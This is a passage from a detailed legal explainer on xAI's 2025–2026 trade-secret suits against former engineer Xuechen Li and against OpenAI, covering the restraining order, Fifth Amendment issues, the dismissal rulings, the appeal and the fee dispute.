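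The order also barred Li from using or sharing xAI's confidential information, destroying evidence, and logging in to his existing devices and accounts. Until xAI confirmed that all its information had been deleted, he could not hold any role in generative AI at OpenAI or another competitor. He also could not discuss generative AI with those companies' employees, suppliers or customers, which, read literally, included anyone who paid for ChatGPT.

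Lin tied the job ban to the files rather than to what Li knew, in keeping with the DTSA's limits on orders that restrict employment. Still, the ban depended on a confirmation that only xAI could give. In other respects the order was milder than the one xAI requested in its complaint. Li could buy new devices and open new accounts if he moved nothing to them from the old ones. The order applied only to devices and accounts he had created or used since joining xAI, and he could withhold communications with his lawyers if he listed them.

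The bans on competing work and on discussing generative AI would last until xAI confirmed the deletion, though Reuters reported that this condition applied to the order as a whole. The whole order would expire at 9 p.m. on October 7, the day of the preliminary injunction hearing, unless Lin or the parties extended it. Such orders normally last no more than 14 days, but both sides had agreed to the longer period.

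Lawyers have since disagreed about what xAI gained from this early win. *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI*, a commentary by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, treats the order as confirmation that xAI was likely to win its trade-secret claim against Li. Lin found that the evidence met the requirements for a restraining order, but her written order did not specify which claim was likely to succeed, and she described xAI's motion as an attempt to stop breaches of the confidentiality agreement. She gave her reasons aloud at the hearing and may have said more there. Any finding at that stage was provisional.

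### The job at OpenAI

Li never worked for OpenAI. OpenAI pointed out in its October 2025 motion that xAI had acknowledged this in its complaint against the company. Li was due to start on August 19, two weeks before Lin issued the restraining order, so the order was not the reason he did not start that day. It is unclear whether OpenAI withdrew the offer or Li gave it up.

OpenAI denies any part in the alleged copying. The company says it did not ask Li to download code, and that he neither sent it any nor told it he had any. If this is true, xAI may have suffered less harm than it feared, but Li would still have to answer for taking the files.

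### The FBI investigation and Li's right to silence

Li faced a possible criminal case from the start of the civil one. At the September 2 hearing, his lawyer warned that parts of the restraining order could force Li to incriminate himself, and that other parts could require access to electronics that had been seized. In June 2026, heise online's *AI secrets* described an FBI investigation as ongoing and mentioned no charges. News outlets do not appear to have reported charges against Li since.

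The Fifth Amendment allows people to refuse, even in a civil case, to give testimony that prosecutors could use against them. It does not protect statements they have already made voluntarily, such as the alleged handwritten admission. But it can cover the act of handing over documents, if doing so confirms that the documents exist, are genuine and are in the person's possession. Li faced this problem with the restraining order, because listing the places where he had kept xAI's files would mean admitting that he had them.

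A criminal jury may not hold a defendant's silence against him, but a civil jury may, as the Supreme Court held in *Baxter v. Palmigiano* (1976). The Ninth Circuit allows this only if there is independent evidence of the fact in question and the other side has no less burdensome way to get the information. If Li refused to say whether he had uploaded files to his own account, xAI could present its security logs, and the jury could then treat his silence as further evidence that he had. If he answered, prosecutors could use his answer.

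Lin dealt with the problem by dividing the order in two. Li could obey the bans on using the files, destroying evidence and working for a competitor without saying anything, so she saw no apparent Fifth Amendment issue there. The order also required him to make disclosures and hand over devices, and she gave him one day to identify which of those things he refused to do. Both sides then had until September 8 to argue whether she should compel him anyway. A judge can also choose to pause a civil case until the related criminal matter ends, and is more likely to do so once prosecutors have brought charges.

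Li's silence would also be a problem for xAI, because he is best placed to say whether any of its files reached OpenAI. In March 2026 Lin refused xAI's request for a six-month pause in the OpenAI trade-secret suit, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reported. xAI later asked again for six months to revise its complaint, and heise online reported that the company hoped the Li suit would produce new evidence against OpenAI in that time. Apparently the Li suit had not yet given xAI the evidence it needed.

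### Later developments and other former employees

Claims Journal and heise online described the Li suit as pending in mid-June 2026, and neither mentioned a settlement, arbitration or judgment. They did not say whether Lin had extended the restraining order, replaced it with an injunction, ruled on the Fifth Amendment dispute or paused the case. The suit's status in early December 2026 is unclear.

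In February 2026, Lin ruled on a motion to dismiss in xAI's trade-secret suit against OpenAI, which is separate from its suit against Li. Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* reported her conclusion that xAI had sued the wrong party, even if its former employees had committed significant thefts. Lin wrote that xAI "may state misappropriation claims against a couple of its former employees," according to heise online's *No plausible claim*. Because she was ruling on a motion to dismiss, this was not a finding that Li had stolen anything.

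Li appears to be the only former employee xAI has sued over trade secrets. xAI has also accused another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, of taking source code, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Escalates OpenAI Fight With New Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2025) reported, but it did so in a suit against OpenAI alone. OpenAI says that a finance executive who left xAI and later joined OpenAI started another dispute by filing an arbitration demand over unlawful activity he said he had seen at xAI.

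## The trade-secret suit against OpenAI

xAI sued OpenAI on September 24, 2025, about four weeks after it sued Li. This time it had to connect the defendant to what its former employees had allegedly taken. Judge Rita Lin ruled twice in 2026 that it had not alleged enough facts to do so.

### When a new employer becomes liable

Lin issued the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Questions for Hearing* (2026), a provisional ruling, on January 30 to focus the lawyers' arguments. In it, she set out the DTSA's test for whether a new employer is liable. The company must have acquired, disclosed or used the secret itself, have induced someone else to do so, or be legally responsible for an employee who did.

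To be liable for receiving or using the secret itself, the company must have known, or had reason to know, that the information was a trade secret and that the person supplying it had obtained it improperly or was breaking a duty of confidence. The company can also be liable if it knew that it had received a trade secret by mistake. Inducement means telling or encouraging someone to take or reveal the secret.

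An employer can also be "vicariously" liable for what its employees do at work, even if it did nothing wrong itself. In a trade-secret case, the employee must have used the secret after starting the new job, as part of that job and at least partly for the employer's benefit. The employer can be liable even if it had forbidden the use.

Suppose the head baker from the earlier example photographs the recipe book and joins the competitor. If the competitor asked for the photographs, it induced the theft. If the baker uses them in the new kitchen, the competitor may also be liable. If the photographs stay on the baker's phone and nobody at the competitor asked for them, only the baker has done anything wrong.

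### The poaching allegations

Courthouse News Service reported that eight engineers and executives left xAI in quick succession in the summer of 2025, nearly all of them for OpenAI. xAI called this a "hiring spree" aimed at its secrets. According to Bloomberg Law, xAI alleged that OpenAI targeted Li and Fraiture because they had access to xAI's source code, and used generous pay to entice them to steal it.

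Much of xAI's case was about the timing of the engineers' contact with OpenAI. Both communicated with the same OpenAI recruiter over Signal, an encrypted messaging app, around the time they allegedly copied files. On July 24 the recruiter messaged Li about a link, which xAI believed led to cloud storage, and xAI says Li uploaded its source code to his own account the next day. The recruiter also replied "nw!", presumably short for "no worries," to a message from Li around the time of one of Li's downloads. The contents of Li's message are unknown.

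Fraiture allegedly sent source code to a personal device the day after he accepted OpenAI's offer, about a month before he started there in a similar role. xAI says he also took a recording of Musk discussing the company's plans.

xAI alleged that the finance executive knew how it built data centers so quickly and took that knowledge to OpenAI. Sherwood News' *Musk's xAI sues OpenAI alleging theft of trade secrets* reported that xAI called this speed its "secret sauce." xAI had completed Colossus, its data center in Memphis, in 122 days. When xAI confronted the executive about confidentiality as he was leaving, he replied with an obscenity, and xAI included a screenshot in its complaint.

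### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed an answer and a motion to dismiss on October 2, 2025. In the answer, OpenAI said that xAI's employees were leaving because of Musk's management, the workload and doubts about the company's future, and that California law entitled them to change jobs. It noted that xAI's general counsel and a co-founder who had led its engineering teams had also left but had not joined OpenAI. xAI's founders had come from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft.

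OpenAI had innocent explanations for many of the details. It said the recruiter's link led to information about pay and benefits and did not let Li upload anything. The finance executive had no contact with OpenAI until several weeks after he left xAI. By xAI's own account, Fraiture had deleted the code from his device before he started at OpenAI. OpenAI also said it requires new employees to agree not to bring in or use a previous employer's confidential information. Nobody has tested OpenAI's account, because the case ended before discovery.

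OpenAI argued in its motion that having access to secrets is not the same as misusing them. Its law firm, Munger, Tolles & Olson (2025), described xAI's theory as "inevitable disclosure," the idea that someone who takes a similar job at a competitor will inevitably use the old employer's secrets. Courts in many states accept that idea. But a California appeals court rejected it in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002) because it would turn confidentiality agreements into bans on working for competitors, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*.

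### The February ruling

xAI filed an amended complaint in October 2025, and OpenAI moved to dismiss that one as well. In her January notice, Lin went through the eight former employees one by one:

| Former employee | What xAI alleged | Why Lin found it insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Li | He copied source code and revealed secrets in a job presentation | He never worked at OpenAI, and no facts showed that it encouraged the copying or knew it was hearing secrets |
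| Fraiture | He copied source code and a recording of Musk | No facts showed that he used either at OpenAI |
| Finance executive | He reacted with hostility when xAI asked him to sign a certificate on leaving | Employees may have many reasons for hostility |
| Two employees | They shared xAI information with an unnamed third party | No facts showed that it was a trade secret or that they shared it as part of their work for OpenAI |
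| One employee | He tried to access xAI information | He did not succeed |
| Two employees | They left for OpenAI | xAI described no specific acts by them |

Her final order of February 24 reached the same result. She wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI," as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reported. The inducement theory failed because xAI had no facts showing that OpenAI told or encouraged anyone to take files. She accepted for the purposes of the motion that several employees had taken files at around the same time, two of them while in touch with the same recruiter, but she did not think this made encouragement plausible. Vicarious liability failed because xAI had no facts showing that anyone had used the material in a job at OpenAI.

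Fraiture's was the closest case, because he allegedly took source code and then did similar work for a competitor. Lin was concerned that if that were enough, a company could face a lawsuit whenever it unknowingly hired someone who had taken files from a previous job, even if the files were never opened again. In her January notice, she called this "a hair's breadth away" from liability for mere possession.

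xAI also had a claim under California's unfair competition law. Lin's provisional view was that the state's trade-secret statute displaced it. xAI argued that the poaching harmed competition in its own right, but she found that the only thing it had described as unfair about the hiring was the pursuit of its secrets. xAI dropped the claim from its next complaint.

Beck Reed Riden's commentary on the October complaint seems to contradict Lin's finding about use. It says xAI had now alleged that OpenAI built xAI's methods into its own training infrastructure. It also describes Li opening his accounts from OpenAI's network, and OpenAI learning about the files during his "onboarding." Those details are hard to reconcile with Li never having started work there.

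xAI may have asserted in general terms that OpenAI used its secrets, without giving facts to support it. Sarah Tishler, who wrote the commentary, later described the complaint differently. After the ruling she wrote that xAI had not alleged that OpenAI received the secrets or incorporated them into its systems. Lin's reading is the safer one.

Tishler also suggests that xAI's early success against Li hurt its case against OpenAI, because the restraining order kept him out of a job where he could have used the files. She says OpenAI revoked his offer after the order, but he had already missed his start date by then, so xAI might have had the same problem even without the order.

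### The request for a pause

Lin gave xAI three weeks, until March 17, to file a better complaint. xAI instead asked for a six-month pause to collect evidence through other litigation. Bloomberg Law reported that OpenAI called the request an attempt to "bully" former employees. Lin refused the request on March 9, writing that a plaintiff must investigate before it sues and that xAI should not have sued OpenAI in September if it lacked the facts it needed. xAI filed its new complaint that month.

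### The June ruling

The new complaint focused on a presentation Li had allegedly given while OpenAI was recruiting him. At xAI he had worked on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, and on post-training, the work developers do on a model after its initial training. xAI said OpenAI was behind in both. It alleged that OpenAI chose Li for that reason, asked him to present a past project and had him meet the leaders of its teams in those areas. OpenAI had said in its October 2025 motion that no such presentation took place, but Lin had to assume it did.

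The judge dismissed the case on June 15 in an *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend* from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. On inducement, she held that asking candidates about their past work is a routine part of hiring and does not amount to asking for secrets, since otherwise any employer who did so could face liability. xAI replied that OpenAI had asked for a technical presentation on a competitor's proprietary methods. But xAI had alleged in its complaint only that OpenAI asked about "technical aspects" of a project, which an engineer can discuss without revealing anything secret.

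xAI also argued that OpenAI should have dropped Li once he revealed secrets, and that its continued interest encouraged him to steal more. For that argument to work, OpenAI's interviewers had to have known, or had reason to know, that they were hearing secrets. xAI pointed to Li's slides, which it said covered its training recipes, the methods that had given the best results and the problems it had found. An xAI engineer had confirmed that they contained trade secrets, and the first page carried the words "confidential material."

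Lin found this insufficient. An OpenAI engineer might not recognize xAI's secrets as an xAI engineer would. xAI had not filed the slides with its complaint or said that Li showed them to anyone. The word "confidential" supported xAI's claim only if the interviewers saw or heard it, understood that it referred to xAI's information rather than Li's confidentiality agreement with OpenAI, and realized that the information was a trade secret and not just sensitive. xAI had not ruled out an obvious innocent alternative at each step.

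She contrasted this with *Genentech v. JHL Biotech* (2019), in which the defendant had allegedly received a report marked with Genentech's name and "Internal Only," along with a warning not to show it to others.

Li's refusal to answer did not help xAI either. In separate litigation, he had invoked the Fifth Amendment when asked whether he shared xAI's secrets with OpenAI. Lin reasoned that even if a court inferred from this that he had shared them, the inference would not show what OpenAI knew.

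Lin found that the claim that Li had disclosed secrets to OpenAI would fail even if OpenAI had known what it was hearing, because xAI had described only "passive receipt." She held that a company "acquires" a secret under the DTSA only through active conduct. She relied partly on *Silvaco v. Intel* (2010), in which a California appeals court interpreted the same word in the state's statute that way. xAI cited *JustMed v. Byce* (2010), in which the Ninth Circuit, interpreting Idaho's law, used a dictionary definition of "acquire" that includes coming into possession of something. Lin thought that definition left the question open.

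This part of the ruling is more open to challenge than her finding on knowledge. *Silvaco* concerned a state law, so it does not bind the Ninth Circuit on the meaning of a federal one. It is also debatable whether a company that asks for a presentation receives its contents passively. But xAI must overturn both parts to revive the disclosure claim.

Lin denied leave to amend because xAI had already had several chances, and she thought another would be futile.

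### Evidence in OpenAI's files

xAI objects that proof of inducement, if it exists, would be in OpenAI's own messages and hiring records, which xAI could see only in discovery. The objection has some force. A recruiter who wanted stolen code would hardly ask for it in an email to Li's work account. The Ninth Circuit recognized the general problem in *Soo Park v. Thompson* (2017), which allows plaintiffs to plead facts "on information and belief" when those facts are peculiarly within the defendant's control. They still need enough other facts to make the inference plausible.

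Ninth Circuit decisions also differ on how to treat innocent explanations. *Starr v. Baca* (2011) held that a complaint survives if both sides' explanations are plausible. Lin relied on *In re Century Aluminum* (2013), which called for facts "tending to exclude" the innocent explanation when only one of the two could be true. A panel that gave more weight to *Starr* might view the recruiter's messages and the timing of the downloads more favorably to xAI.

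The objection is much weaker for the presentation. xAI evidently had Li's slides, since it described them page by page. It could have asked to file them under seal, which would have let Lin see how detailed they were without making them public. It also chose not to allege that Li had displayed them, and OpenAI had no control over either decision.

### Proving use inside a trained model

If the case had continued, xAI would have had to prove either that OpenAI used its secrets or that it acquired them wrongfully. Use is often visible from outside the company. In *Autodesk v. ZWCAD* (2015), Autodesk pointed out that a competitor's software had the same bugs as its own. In *WeRide v. Kun Huang* (2019), a court granted the self-driving car company WeRide a preliminary injunction, partly because a competitor had demonstrated advanced driving ten weeks after WeRide's former hardware chief left.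 WeRide's expert said that nobody could have developed it independently so fast. The competitor had also mounted its radar in the same unusual place as WeRide, where WeRide's code would work.

Beck Reed Riden doubts that such clues would help much against an AI laboratory. New models improve quickly across the whole industry, so a sudden advance at OpenAI would not be evidence that it used xAI's secrets. Inspecting the finished model would not settle the matter either, because training produces a huge set of numbers with no readable record of the methods used. Several laboratories can also arrive at the same method independently.

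The commentary also cites admissions by Altman and by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that developers do not fully understand how their models work. But xAI would only have to show what OpenAI's engineers did, not explain how a model works. It could do that with code repositories, training logs and internal messages, but it never got to see those records.

Some of what xAI says was in Li's slides would be even harder to trace. A competitor that knew which training methods had failed could skip months of experiments, and the only evidence might be that it never ran them.

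### The appeal and the request for legal fees

xAI filed its notice of appeal on July 13 and its opening brief on August 24. According to MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret* (2026), it argues that Lin misapplied the DTSA and wrongly discounted corroborating allegations from former xAI employees. It says her ruling sets "an impossibly high bar" and gives bad actors "a roadmap" for avoiding liability. News outlets do not appear to have reported OpenAI's reply brief or a decision by early December 2026.

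Hours after xAI gave notice of its appeal, OpenAI asked Lin to order xAI to pay more than $1 million in legal expenses, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*. The DTSA requires bad faith for such an award, and federal courts in California usually look for both a claim with no real basis and an improper motive.

Daily Journal's *OpenAI seeks $1M in fees, accuses xAI of bad-faith trade secrets suit* (2026) also covered the fee request. In its 2025 answer, OpenAI had already said that xAI wanted publicity and hoped to scare its remaining employees out of leaving. It said that xAI had ignored its pre-suit requests for details of the missing information and had never sought a restraining order against OpenAI. OpenAI can also quote Lin's remark in March that xAI should not have sued without the facts. But Lin had also said that xAI might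 have valid claims against a couple of its former employees, so its complaint about stolen files was not baseless. Apparently, no ruling on the fee request has been reported.

Apple filed a similar suit against OpenAI in the same federal district on July 10, 2026, accusing OpenAI of stealing hardware secrets. Apple alleges that OpenAI's chief hardware officer, Tang Tan, told Apple employees interviewing for jobs to bring designs and prototypes to "show and tell" sessions. xAI never alleged that kind of direct request in its own case.
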